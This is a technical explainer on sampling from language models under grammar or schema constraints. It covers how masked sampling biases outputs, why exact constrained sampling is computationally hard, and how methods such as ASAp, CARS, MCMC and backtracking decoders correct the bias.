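In speculative decoding, the main model checks a draft model's proposals using a rule that preserves the main model's distribution. Nie and colleagues examine speculative decoding with a mask. The mask applies to both models, so the rule compares two masked distributions.

Let d(v) be the draft model's masked probability for token v and q(v) the main model's. The system draws a token from d and accepts it with probability min(1, q(v)/d(v)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under q than under d, in proportion to the difference. Token v therefore has probability min(d(v), q(v)) of appearing through acceptance and max(q(v) − d(v), 0) of appearing as a replacement. These add up to q(v), the probability of v under ordinary masked sampling.

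Speculative decoding therefore neither reduces nor increases the bias. Developers often call the technique lossless, which with a mask means that it preserves the masked distribution, not the constrained target. Nie and colleagues checked this in 33 combinations of models and grammars, and the outputs were always within 0.007 of the predicted masked distribution in total variation distance. To sample from the constrained target, the system would have to weight the main model's probabilities by future validity before the comparison.

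### How far masked sampling is from the target

Nie and colleagues report their largest distance for a real model on balanced parentheses. With Qwen3-8B, the distance between masked sampling and the constrained target was 0.996, out of a maximum of 1. They allowed strings of up to 16 characters, nested at most three deep, which gives 988 valid strings, including the empty one.

Masked sampling would still be much better for someone who wanted a string of parentheses. In a follow-up, Nie and colleagues measured its distance from the model's exact probabilities for valid strings as 0.99995. The unmasked model produced a valid string with a probability of only about 1.4 in 100 million, nearly all of it from stopping immediately. Sampling from the exact probabilities for valid strings would therefore return the empty string almost every time. The distance implies that masked sampling returns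 it only about once in 20,000 outputs.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* described an empty-string problem in 2023. It suggested that the problem comes from a mismatch between the grammar and the text to which the model assigns high probability, especially without fine-tuning for the task.

Nie and colleagues also report a distance of 0.418 for the same 988 strings using a toy language model instead of Qwen3-8B. The toy model's target is less extreme, so it shows more clearly how masking changes the strings. Masked sampling produced strings that averaged 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 under the target, and had an average nesting depth of 1.72 instead of 1.09. This is because masked sampling follows the toy model's tendency to open parentheses without accounting for the greater chance that strings with little nesting will end validly.

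The results on small JSON languages are closer to practical use. Each language was a finite list of JSON objects in a fixed layout. Nie and colleagues computed Qwen3-8B's probability for every object, so these distances contain no sampling error.

| Fields in the object | Valid objects | Distance | Example of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 3 | 0.19 | "error" rises from 8% to 27% |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.42 | type b rises from 1.7% to 43.8% |
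| Action and target | 18 | 0.17 | probability shifts between combinations of fields |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.68 | the most likely path changes from metrics to api |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.24 | a true flag with code 000 rises from 1.0% to 12.1% |

Across three prompt wordings for each of the four smallest languages, the distance averaged 0.41 and was never below 0.12, so the distances were not due to a single prompt.

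These figures do not measure the bias for a typical schema. Nie and colleagues could compute exact distances only where they could list the valid outputs or describe them with a small automaton, which excludes ordinary objects with free text. Özgü and colleagues studied larger grammars, for formulas on binary numbers and for database queries, and had to estimate the target distribution from samples. On average, the KL divergence of masked sampling was four to five times that of a sampler with an approximate correction for future validity.

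A mask that is too strict causes a separate distortion. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* compares the probabilities a model assigns to TypeScript programs generated with and without a constraint. The constrained programs were less probable, largely because the checker supported only part of the language. The effect was strongest in runs that timed out. Weighting the permitted tokens by future validity cannot correct this, because it cannot restore programs that the mask has excluded.

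### Formatting habits can change the answer

The constrained target, which is the model's distribution conditioned on the output being valid, can also differ from what a user would consider the model's preference. Suppose a model must answer a question with only "yes" or "no". Without the constraint, it starts with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. It stops immediately after "yes" only 10% of the time, because it usually goes on to explain, but it stops immediately after "no" half of the time. The complete output is therefore "yes" 7% of the time and "no" 15% of the time, so the constrained target gives "no" a probability of about 68%.

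The two valid outputs have probabilities of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "yes" and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the other answer. The probability of "yes" is therefore only 32% under the constrained target, compared with 70% under masked sampling. The target is faithful to the model's distribution over complete texts, but that distribution reflects both which answer the model chooses and how often it explains that answer. A user who wants to know which answer the model favors would probably prefer the masked figure.

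Something similar may have happened in the status example. A model would normally add a message when reporting an error, so if the format has no place for one, the unmasked model will rarely produce a valid object after "error". Nie and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, the low share of errors under the target partly reflects the missing message field, and not only the probability the model assigns to an error.

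### When the gap is small

The bias is small if the model usually follows the format without a mask. Each sum Zₜ is at most 1, so masking never lowers the probability of a valid output y (q(y) ≥ P(y)). The target probability of y is P(y) / P(V), so masked sampling can fall short of it by at most a fraction 1 − P(V). Summing these shortfalls over all valid outputs bounds the total variation distance between the masked and target distributions by 1 − P(V). For example, if 98% of a model's unmasked outputs follow a schema, the distance is at most 0.02. The bound holds for any mask that permits every valid output. A prompt that makes the model follow the format without a mask therefore also limits the bias.

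The gap can be small even when P(V) is low, if the permitted tokens at each step are about equally likely to lead to a valid output. Nie and colleagues expect this for many simple regular expressions and permissive schemas, and found only small gaps for strings of a's followed by b's.

The gap can be large even when the automaton is simple. In another test, the model wrote 30 binary digits, each of which was 1 with probability 0.7, and the output could contain at most 15 ones. An automaton with 496 states can check this rule, but the distance was 0.909. The mask has no effect until the output contains 15 ones, which takes about 21 digits on average, and then it permits only zeros. The target spreads the ones evenly over the output, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 0.482, but masked sampling uses 0.7. With other limits on a total, the model can also reach the limit early, and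 the mask then determines the rest of the output.

### When a user wants one good answer

Despite its bias, a masked attempt is at least as likely to produce the correct answer as an unmasked one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove this for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning before the answer, provided that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. The answer's masked probability is its unmasked probability, P(y), divided by a product that is at most 1, so it cannot be lower than P(y). It is strictly higher if the mask removes any probability while the answer is being generated.

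Suppose the correct answer in the digit example is 992, one of the outputs that masked sampling makes too rare. The unmasked model produces it 0.1% of the time, masked sampling 1.6%, and retrying until an output is valid, which samples from the constrained target, 2.8%. Masking is therefore much better than a single unmasked attempt but worse than retrying. If the correct answer is 299, masked sampling produces it 12.5% of the time, more often than either alternative.

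Always choosing the most probable permitted token has the same problem, because that choice also ignores how likely the model's later tokens are to be valid. In Park and colleagues' example, the model considers 0 and 1 about equally likely at the start. If 0 is slightly more probable, the output is always 00000, which does not end in 1 as the prompt requires.

If a program can check the outputs, a user can draw many and keep a correct one. The bias then matters only if it makes correct outputs too rare to appear among those drawn. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each of 30 program-writing problems, both with ordinary masking and with an algorithm that gradually corrects the bias. The two methods solved almost the same problems, although the number of correct outputs per problem sometimes differed greatly.

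The bias matters more when a user relies on the output frequencies, for example in fuzzing or in estimating the probability a model assigns to each answer. In the status example, 1,000 masked outputs would include about 270 errors, compared with about 80 under the constrained target.

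## Why exact sampling under a constraint is computationally hard

To remove this bias, a sampler would have to weight each permitted token by its future validity. Future validity is harder to compute than a budget-aware mask, which depends only on whether a valid completion exists. It depends on the model's probability for every valid completion, and there can be too many completions to sum over.

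*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) gives the example of a sentence that has to end with the word "dog". Any unfinished sentence with room for one more word can meet this constraint. But to find the probability that the model ends a 20-token sentence with "dog", we would have to add up the probabilities of all such sentences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 19 free positions, there are 10⁹⁵. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a model that chooses every token independently, where the answer is the probability of "dog" at the last position.

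A huge sum can sometimes be computed without adding every term. In the three-digit example, the running total was enough to determine future validity because the model ignored the prefix. If a model's probabilities depend only on a small state, such as the last two tokens, dynamic programming can compute the sum by tracking that state together with the automaton's. But a language model's probabilities can depend on the entire prefix, so two prefixes with the same running total may have different future validities.

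### A counting problem inside a language model

The proof that no shortcut works for every model uses logical formulas whose variables are either true (1) or false (0). An example is

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

An assignment gives each variable a value and satisfies the formula if it makes the whole formula true. Of the eight assignments, 010 fails the first part, and 101 and 111 fail the second. The other five satisfy the formula.

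Checking one assignment is quick, but m variables have 2ᵐ assignments. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any of them satisfies the formula. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm for SAT exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give one for SAT and for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. #P-hardness is the equivalent for counting problems, such as finding the number of satisfying assignments.

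Pachet and Roy turn any formula with m variables into an autoregressive model:

1. The model writes m tokens, each of which is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Together they form a random assignment.
2. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes the end token with probability 1.
3. Otherwise, it writes one of two filler tokens, each with probability 1/2, and then the end token.

Every next-token probability is quick to compute, because the hardest step is checking a single assignment. The constraint is that the output must have exactly m + 1 tokens, including the end token. Only satisfying assignments produce outputs of that length, and each has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so

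P(length m + 1) = number of satisfying assignments / 2ᵐ

For the example formula, this probability is 5/8. Multiplying the probability by 2ᵐ gives the number of satisfying assignments, so computing P(V) exactly for every such model is #P-hard, even though a simple automaton can check the length.

The same difficulty arises at each token. Three of the four assignments that start with 0 satisfy the example formula, as do two of the four that start with 1, so the first token should be 0 with probability 3/5. Masked sampling uses 1/2, because a mask that checks only the length permits both 0 and 1. If the model writes 101, the mask then permits only the end token, which the model gives probability zero.

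The exact computation is no easier with a real softmax, which never gives a token exactly zero probability. Suppose the model stops after a wrong assignment with probability 0.01. The probability of the required length is then 0.01 + 0.99 × N/2ᵐ, where N is the number of satisfying assignments, so computing it exactly still gives N.

### Computing a probability and drawing a sample

The theorem is about computing a probability, which can be hard even when sampling is easy. If half of all assignments satisfy the formula, generating assignments until one satisfies it gives an exact sample after two attempts on average, without requiring the exact number of satisfying assignments. If only one assignment in 2⁵⁰ satisfies the formula, this takes about a quadrillion attempts on average.

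No exact sampler can be efficient for every formula unless SAT can be solved efficiently. In the original construction, assignments that don't satisfy the formula never have the required length, so an exact sampler would return a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. A program could then solve SAT by running the sampler and checking the result.

Approximating the probability does not avoid the problem either. An estimate that is always within a constant factor of the true probability, such as a factor of two, would have to distinguish zero from every positive probability, which again solves SAT. Running the model many times and counting the valid outputs easily estimates the probability to within one percentage point. But this can be too coarse, because the correct rule for the next token depends on the ratios between future validities, which may all be far below 1%.

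### Sums, gaps and the most probable output

Conditioning on a syllable count is at least as hard as conditioning on a length. Pachet and Roy reduce the length problem to the syllable problem by counting every token as one syllable, so a line of K syllables is an output of K tokens. They describe this reduction as deliberately simple.

A small change to their model makes the constraint an ordinary sum of digits. The model follows each random bit with its opposite, so that every pair adds 1 to the total, and then writes a final 0 if the assignment satisfies the formula or a 1 if it does not. The digits sum to m exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. With the example formula, 110 becomes 1010010, which sums to 3, while 010 becomes 0110011, which sums to 4. The probability that the digits sum to m is again the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ.

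Filling a gap in a text has the same difficulty. The model can start from the text before the gap, but the text after the gap is a constraint on tokens it has yet to generate. Pachet and Roy point out that many systems for filling gaps in text or music use a model trained for that purpose. Such a system does not sample from the original model's conditional distribution.

Their construction also shows that finding the most probable output is NP-hard, even without a constraint. Each satisfying assignment leads to one output with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Every other assignment leads to two outputs, one per filler token, each with half that probability. The most probable output therefore has m + 1 tokens exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The problem remains NP-hard if the output must have a fixed length or syllable count.

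### Grammars and ambiguity

In these proofs, the constraint is trivial and the model is complicated. Nie and colleagues prove a hardness result for the opposite case, in which the model gives every symbol the same probability, whatever came before, and a context-free grammar defines the valid strings of length n. The future validity of a first symbol is then the number of valid strings that start with it, divided by the number of ways to choose the remaining n − 1 symbols. Multiplying each first symbol's future validity by the number of ways to choose the remaining symbols, then adding the results, gives the total number of valid strings. Computing this total is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general.

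But the proof needs ambiguous grammars, which can derive the same string in more than one way. Dynamic programming can efficiently count the derivations of length-n strings by combining the counts for shorter strings. In an ambiguous grammar, this counts some strings more than once. For example, it would count a ten-letter string 4,862 times in Alpay and Senturk's grammar that joins shorter strings. In an unambiguous grammar, each string has only one derivation, so the number of derivations equals the number of strings. *A Unifying Perspective on Succinct Data Representations* (2023) confirms that this method takes polynomial time.

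Two other papers find the same boundary for slightly richer models. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (2025) considers strings whose letters are chosen independently, with separate probabilities for each position. The probability that such a string is valid is easy to compute for an unambiguous grammar, but #P-hard for a particular language that has no unambiguous grammar. *Marginal Inference queries in Hidden Markov Models under context-free grammar constraints* (2022) considers models that choose each symbol according to a hidden state. It gives an efficient algorithm for unambiguous grammars and proves that the problem is NP-hard for ambiguous ones, even if no string has more than two derivations.

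JSON and most programming languages have deterministic grammars, which are never ambiguous. For these formats, exact sampling is hard because the language model's next-token probabilities depend on the prefix, not because of the grammar.

Nondeterministic automata have a similar problem. They may accept the same text along several paths, so a recursion that adds up probabilities would count the text once for each path. The backward recursion for budget-aware masks is unaffected because it only checks whether at least one path exists.

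Counting the length-n strings of an ambiguous grammar is hard only if the count must be exact. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time randomised algorithm that estimates this count to any chosen relative accuracy, which also yields an efficient, almost uniform sampler over those strings. The algorithm does not extend to arbitrary autoregressive models, where such an estimate would solve SAT.

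### Training a new model for the constraint

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, it is impossible in general to train a second model whose ordinary next-token probabilities match the constrained target. Sampling from such a model would avoid these calculations.

Their base model generates a formula, a # sign and an assignment, and the constraint requires the assignment to satisfy the formula. After the example formula, `#110` is valid and `#010` is not. An efficient autoregressive model that matched the target exactly would give positive probability to a formula followed by # only if the formula had a satisfying assignment. Multiplying the model's next-token probabilities along that prefix would then solve SAT. A softmax alone cannot produce the target's zero probabilities, but the proof also covers models that produce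 them with a mask.

Kim and colleagues adapted the argument from *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021). That paper allows unlimited training and lets the number of parameters grow polynomially with the length of the text. It shows that, even so, no efficient autoregressive model can give positive probability to exactly the strings that consist of a formula and a satisfying assignment. The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a larger model could store some answers in its parameters. The result does not cover exponentially large models, which could store all the answers in a lookup table.

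Lin and colleagues also prove that, for some distributions, no such model can approximate all the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor, even if every string has positive probability. In another case, any model that gives every valid string positive probability must rank some invalid string at least as high as a valid one.

The target itself can still be easy to sample. If Kim and colleagues' base model writes ten random clauses of three different variables each, a random assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, so retrying would produce an exact sample after about four attempts on average. Each retry starts with a new formula as well as a new assignment, whereas a left-to-right model has to finish the formula it has started. Kim and colleagues' own method combines retries with a trained approximation of the target.

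### A number followed by its prime factors

These proofs rely on access to the model's probabilities. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves limits for any efficient program that samples the next token given the prefix, even if nobody can compute the program's probabilities.

*Theoretical Limitations of Autoregressive Models* (Wu, 2023) gives an example in which the output must be a number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can choose the primes 53 and 59, multiply them, and print 3127, 53, 59. A left-to-right sampler has to write 3127 first and then factor it, because the text is the only information it carries from one step to the next. Cryptographers assume that factoring is infeasible for numbers with many hundreds of digits.

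The same argument applies to any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let f be such a function on strings of n bits, and let the target be f(x) followed by x, where x is random. A base model that writes 2n random bits has this target distribution under the constraint that the first half equals f of the second half. Only one output in 2ⁿ is valid, so retrying until the constraint is met takes 2ⁿ attempts on average.

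Arnon and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between this target and any efficient left-to-right sampler must exceed log₂ n bits for large n. Otherwise, an attacker could give the sampler f(x) as the prefix. With probability at least 1/n, the continuation would be an input that f maps to f(x), so f would not be one-way.

The task is easy for a sampler that can insert tokens anywhere. It writes x first and then inserts the bits of f(x) in front of it, which samples the target exactly. The Insertion Transformer, a language model from 2019, generates text by inserting tokens at any position. Writing from right to left would also work here, as would a JSON schema that puts the factors before the product.

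Lin and colleagues describe another solution, in which the model first writes hidden text that a program later removes. The hidden text could contain the prime factors, so that the model only has to multiply them. It must come before the output, because hidden text at the end adds no power. But this method makes the probability of a visible output hard to compute, because it is a sum over all hidden texts that could have led to that output.

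A small private memory helps a sampler little. Arnon and colleagues show that a sampler without memory can approximate one with k bits of memory, with computational overhead that grows roughly as 2ᵏ. Ten bits therefore reduce the computation needed by at most a factor of about a thousand, while storing two large primes takes many hundreds of bits.

Generating the string in a different fixed order does not always help either. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Under standard assumptions, a sampler with little memory cannot closely match the generator's output distribution, whatever fixed order it uses. Arnon and colleagues construct a generator whose output can be sampled if the sampler may insert bits at any position. The sampler writes bits that encode the seed, uses them to generate the rest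 of the string, and then inserts random bits that conceal the seed.

Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, Arnon and colleagues show that insertion also has limits. They construct outputs of 2t tokens in which any t tokens determine f(x) but reveal nothing about x, while all 2t reveal x. Whichever half the sampler writes first fixes f(x), and the sampler must then find a matching x, whereas an ordinary program can choose x at the start. The proof requires a vocabulary that grows with output length, and it is not known whether a small vocabulary would suffice.

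### Everyday formats and trained models

Hardness results rule out a method that stays efficient on every case as the cases grow, but they do not show that a particular schema is hard for a particular model. If a schema allows only 24 objects, a program can compute each one's probability under the model and sample from the target directly. If 90% of a model's outputs are valid, retrying until one is valid takes about 1.1 attempts on average, even if computing that percentage exactly would be hard.

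The models in the proofs are also unusual, since they check logical formulas or reverse one-way functions. A trained model's probabilities can depend on the whole prefix, but the theorems do not settle whether a short summary of the prefix could still predict future validity well for ordinary text. Lin and colleagues also do not know whether autoregressive models cannot represent most languages with an efficient checker, or only specially constructed ones.

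Pachet and Roy suggest that their results help explain why language models often miss a line length by one syllable. This explanation is weaker than the theorems. Exact probabilities are hard to compute, but generating a single valid line does not require them. If the number of syllables in each token is known, a mask that tracks the remaining syllables can guarantee a twelve-syllable line. The failures in Vasileva's tests point to a simpler cause, poor order calibration.

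## Correcting the bias by generating repeatedly

The hardness results do not rule out methods that use more computation on each output. A program can generate an output, record what it found along the way or compare the output with another one, and then generate again. These methods differ in how many generations they need and in whether their earliest outputs have the right probabilities.

### Lowering the estimates after each sample

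Park and colleagues proposed adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), which starts as ordinary masked sampling and gradually corrects itself. It stores an estimate F̂ of the future validity of each prefix. The estimate is 0 for a prefix that cannot be completed and 1 for a completable prefix that no sample has visited yet. For a visited prefix x, it is

F̂(x) = sum over all tokens v of p(v | x) × F̂(xv)

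After finishing an output, ASAp applies this formula to each of the output's prefixes, from longest to shortest. To generate the next output, it multiplies each token's probability by F̂(xv) and rescales. This is the correct rule for the next token, except that it uses an estimate of future validity instead of the true value.

The earlier grammar, which permits only 00000 and the 16 five-bit strings starting with 1, shows how the update works. If a model writes five uniformly random bits, masked sampling gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

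If the first sample is 00000, ASAp starts its update at the prefix 0000. The mask removed the token 1 there, which had probability 1/2, so the estimate falls from 1 to 1/2. The same happens at 000, 00 and 0, whose estimates fall to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The prefix 1 keeps its estimate of 1, which is correct because all its continuations are valid. For the next sample, the first bit has weight 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 if it is 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 if it is 1. After rescaling, 0 has its correct probability of 1/17, so sampling 00000 once is enough to correct the distribution exactly.

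If the first sample starts with 1, the mask removes nothing and the estimates stay the same, so the second sample is again 00000 with probability 1/2. It takes two samples on average to reach 00000, and until then the outputs are as biased as under plain masking.

ASAp still applies the mask, so its outputs are valid whenever masked sampling's outputs are. Park and colleagues prove that F̂ is never below the true future validity, because it treats every unexplored completable prefix as certain to succeed. They also prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, provided the model eventually stops generating.

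### Why the estimates converge slowly

In the example of three digits that must sum to 20, one sample can make the distribution worse. Suppose the first sample is 992. The estimate for the prefix 99 falls to 0.1, its true value. The estimate for 9, whose true value is 0.08, falls only to 0.71 because the other seven permitted second digits still count as certain to succeed.

Meanwhile, the estimates for first digits 2 to 8 stay at 1. A 9 should be the most likely first digit, but it is now the least likely of the digits 2 to 9, and the total variation distance from the target rises from 0.22 to 0.24. The estimates become exact only once ASAp has produced all 36 valid outputs. Most practical grammars have too many valid outputs to generate them all.

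In Park and colleagues' tests with 2,000 samples per problem, ASAp's speed of convergence varied widely. On a problem about combining names, ASAp converged quickly and produced 1,588 correct programs, compared with 12 for masking. On a problem about extracting initials, both methods remained far from the target, and ASAp produced 69 correct programs, compared with 363 for masking. On some problems, the KL divergence had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

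Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 samples for each of 14 bit-vector grammars, which describe formulas on short binary numbers. ASAp ended up further from the target than plain masking on 11 of them, and took an average of 16.6 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for plain masking. With a full SQL grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes because the program tracked every possible parse separately.

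### Discarding an output that breaks the constraint

ASAp's early samples are biased because it forces each run to end in a valid output, however improbable. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), by Parys and colleagues, keeps the record of invalid prefixes but doesn't force each run to end in a valid output. It masks only what earlier attempts have ruled out, and if the new output breaks the constraint, it discards that output and starts again. After every attempt, CARS records all the invalid next tokens at each valid prefix along the path, including those the model did not choose.

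This makes even the first returned output an exact sample from the target distribution. The record never rules out a valid output, so if the outputs still allowed have total probability R, the next attempt produces each valid output y with probability P(y)/R. R is the same for every y, so the relative probabilities of valid outputs always match the target. In the five-bit example, the first string that CARS returns is 00000 with probability 1/17, compared with 1/2 for ASAp.

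If the first attempt in the three-digit example is 473, which fails, plain rejection sampling discards it, and the next attempt still has a 3.6% chance of success. CARS rules out 0 and 1 as first digits, 0 to 6 after a 4, and 0 to 8 after 47. These outputs make up 27.9% of the total probability, so excluding them raises the next attempt's chance of success to 5.0%. The older method of adaptive rejection sampling rules out only the failed output or its shortest invalid prefix, which here is 473 itself, with 0.1% of the probability.

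Parys and colleagues counted generations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. One required 100 distinct valid molecules in a chemical notation, and the other a valid SQL query for each question.

| Method | Generations for 100 molecules | Generations per SQL query |
|---|---|---|
| Masked sampling | 100 | 1.00 |
| CARS | 183 | 1.11 |
| Adaptive rejection sampling | 220 | 1.39 |
| Plain rejection sampling | 793 | 2.06 |
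| Markov chain Monte Carlo, ten steps | 1,000 | 10.00 |

CARS has no upper limit on the number of attempts, and it works poorly when failed attempts share few prefixes. If an output must have a particular token at position 20, each failed attempt rules out endings for only one of a vast number of 19-token prefixes. When the task was to generate SQLite test files and the prompt included the grammar, no exact method got 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

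Parys and colleagues prove that the expected probability that an attempt removes never increases from one attempt to the next. A program can therefore stop updating the record once the gains become small, and its outputs remain exact.

### Replacing part of a valid output

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) makes a series of random changes, chosen so that the results approach a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues apply it to complete valid outputs:

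1. Generate an output x with masked sampling.
2. Cut x at a random point and keep the tokens before the cut.
3. Generate the rest again with masked sampling to obtain a proposed output y.
4. Replace x with y with a certain acceptance probability, or else keep x.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and returns the output it has at the end. This output is always valid if masked sampling always finishes with a valid output.

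The acceptance probability follows from a balance condition. Write π for the constrained target, q(y | x) for the probability of proposing y from x, and a(x → y) for the probability of accepting it. If x already has the target distribution, a step preserves that distribution as long as moves between any two outputs are equally frequent in both directions:

π(x) × q(y | x) × a(x → y) = π(y) × q(x | y) × a(y → x)

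To accept as many moves as possible, we set the larger of the two acceptance probabilities to 1. This gives the Metropolis–Hastings rule:

a(x → y) = min(1, [π(y) × q(x | y)] / [π(x) × q(y | x)])

The target probabilities are π(x) = P(x)/P(V) and π(y) = P(y)/P(V). P(V) is hard to compute, but it cancels in their ratio.

If the cut is always at the start, q(y | x) is the probability of y under masked sampling. As in the formula for the bias, this is P(y)/Z(y), where Z(y) is the product of the permitted tokens' total probabilities at each step. The model's probabilities then cancel as well:

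a(x → y) = min(1, Z(y)/Z(x))

In the digit example, Z is 0.008 for 299 and 0.064 for 992. If the current output is 299 and the proposal is 992, the ratio is 8 and the program always accepts. If the current output is 992 and the proposal is 299, it accepts with probability 1/8. These acceptance probabilities exactly offset the bias, because masked sampling proposes 299 eight times as often as 992.

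The program can also cut at other points. If it keeps only the first 9 of 992, it may propose 929, and it always accepts this change because masked sampling is unbiased after the first digit. But 299 and 992 start with different digits, so only a cut at the start can turn one into the other.

With cuts at the start, the digit example converges quickly. Masked sampling gives every valid output at least 36/64 of its target probability, so each step multiplies the total variation distance by at most 28/64, or about 0.44. The distance starts at 0.22 and falls below 0.004 after five steps.

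Convergence is slow if masked sampling rarely proposes the outputs that are most likely under the target distribution. In the balanced-parentheses test by Nie and colleagues, the target distribution put almost all its probability on the empty string, which masked sampling produced about once in 20,000 outputs. The chance of generating the empty string in the initial output or the ten steps after it would be at most about 1 in 1,800.

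Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distance from the target never increases with another step and approaches zero, provided that a cut at the start is always possible. The theorem does not give a stopping point, and Parys and colleagues criticize MCMC because the user has to guess the number of steps.

### Where to cut

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested three ways to choose the cut:

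- Uniform chooses every position with equal probability.
- Priority favors positions where the model was uncertain about the next token.
- Restart always cuts at the start and regenerates everything.

They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kinds of problem as Park and colleagues, with 100 runs per setting. On the bit-vector problems, the KL divergence from the target after ten steps was lower than with masking by a factor of 2.1 for uniform, 2.4 for priority and 5.1 for restart. Compared with ASAp after the same number of steps, the factors were 4.0, 5.1 and 8.7. The factors are approximate because the researchers had to estimate the target from the outputs that appeared in their experiments.

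Restart came closest to the target even though it reuses nothing from the current output. One likely reason is that a late cut keeps the early tokens, which contain all the bias in the digit example. Changing only the end of an output cannot correct a first token that masked sampling chooses too often.

In a fuzzing test, however, priority gave the best results. The researchers generated 100 SQLite test files with each method, had a fuzzer mutate them for an hour, and measured the share of SQLite's branches that had run. Masked sampling reached 28.3%. Priority reached 30.0% after two steps, 32.7% after five and 33.7% after ten, while restart reached 32.4% after ten. ASAp's figure is 29.9% in the text of the paper but 28.7% in its results table.

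Among the three kinds of cut, those further from the target covered slightly more branches. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that priority cuts produce variants of the same file, which may be particularly useful for fuzzing. The test therefore supports using MCMC instead of masking, but does not show that the sampler closest to the target finds the most bugs.

### Going back after a violation

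CARS discards a whole output after a violation, even if only the last token was wrong. Masking avoids this waste but never revises earlier tokens. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, propose a compromise in which the model writes without a mask until a checker finds a violation. The method then removes the violating text from the distribution and decides how many of the earlier tokens to keep.

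It makes this decision with the acceptance rule from speculative decoding, treating the partial output as the draft and the distribution without the violation as the main model. It applies the rule to each token in order until one is rejected, then replaces that token and continues generating from there.

Melcer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two-letter strings of A and B, all equally likely, in which AA is forbidden. The target gives AB, BA and BB a third each, while masked sampling produces AB half the time. With their method, there are two ways to produce AB:

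- The model writes AB directly, with probability 1/4.
- The model writes AA, also with probability 1/4. Without AA, the probability that the first letter is A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the method keeps the A with probability 2/3 and then changes the second letter to B. This contributes 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6.

The total is 5/12, or about 42%, halfway between masking's 50% and the correct 33%. Some bias remains because the method revisits the first letter only after drawing a violation. If the model writes AB, the method never adjusts for the fact that half of the strings starting with A are forbidden.

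Finished outputs contain no violations that the checker can detect, but their distribution is not exact. Correcting it fully would require checking for violations in continuations that the model has not written, which Melcer and colleagues reject because it would take too much computation.

They tested the method on lipograms, texts that avoid a particular letter. Mistral-7B-Instruct received 25 prompts, each banning one vowel. Here are the average model calls per token of output and the quality ratings from 1 to 5:

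| Method | Calls per token | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.0 | 4.68 |
| Masking | 1.0 | 3.56 |
| Melcer and colleagues' method | 4.2 | 4.52 |
| Restart after each violation | 321 | 1.72 |

Masking often led the model to misspell words. When it had to explain how to tie a tie without using the letter I, it wrote about a "necktube". The restart method usually reached its limit of 2,000 calls after a few words, which explains its low rating. Only four people rated the texts, and each text received one rating, so small differences in ratings mean little.

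The restart method that Melcer and colleagues call ASAp differs from Park and colleagues' algorithm. It uses no mask and goes back to the beginning after each violation, so it is a form of adaptive rejection sampling, and its accepted outputs are exact. Its slowness here is therefore not evidence about the speed of the masked version.

Programs in which violations are rarer required far fewer extra calls. Melcer and colleagues used a checker for undefined names in Python code and looked at the tasks where it changed at least one output. With a 15-billion-parameter model, their method needed 8% more calls than unconstrained generation, while restarting needed 56% more.

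### Going back before a violation

*AdapTrack* introduces a method that reconsiders earlier tokens even when the model has not written a violation. Whenever it reaches a new prefix, it checks every possible next token, as a mask would, and adds up the probability of the invalid ones. It then updates its estimate of how likely each earlier prefix is to lead to a valid output, and decides whether to keep each token already written.

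In the example with AA forbidden, if the first letter is A, the method detects that half of the continuations are invalid. It then keeps the A with probability 2/3 before choosing a second letter. It therefore outputs AB with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is the exact value.

The method is also exact on the first output in the five-bit example. It starts with 0 half the time and keeps that 0 with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 as it discovers the invalid continuations. Multiplying these by 1/2 gives a 1/17 probability of returning 00000. ASAp would have returned 00000 whenever it started with 0, and applied the correction only to later outputs.

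The paper also gives a programming example, in which a model has to name the function that computes the rank of a matrix in a recent version of the PyTorch library. The model starts with "matrix" 60.5% of the time, nearly always as the start of `matrix_rank`, but that name no longer exists. Masked sampling then usually writes `matrix_power`, a different operation that the unconstrained model gives a probability of 0.2%. Once the method detects that "rank" is invalid, the correct probability of starting with "matrix" is 0.55%. It therefore keeps that start with a probability of 0.9% and otherwise goes back, which usually leads to the valid name `linalg.matrix_rank`.

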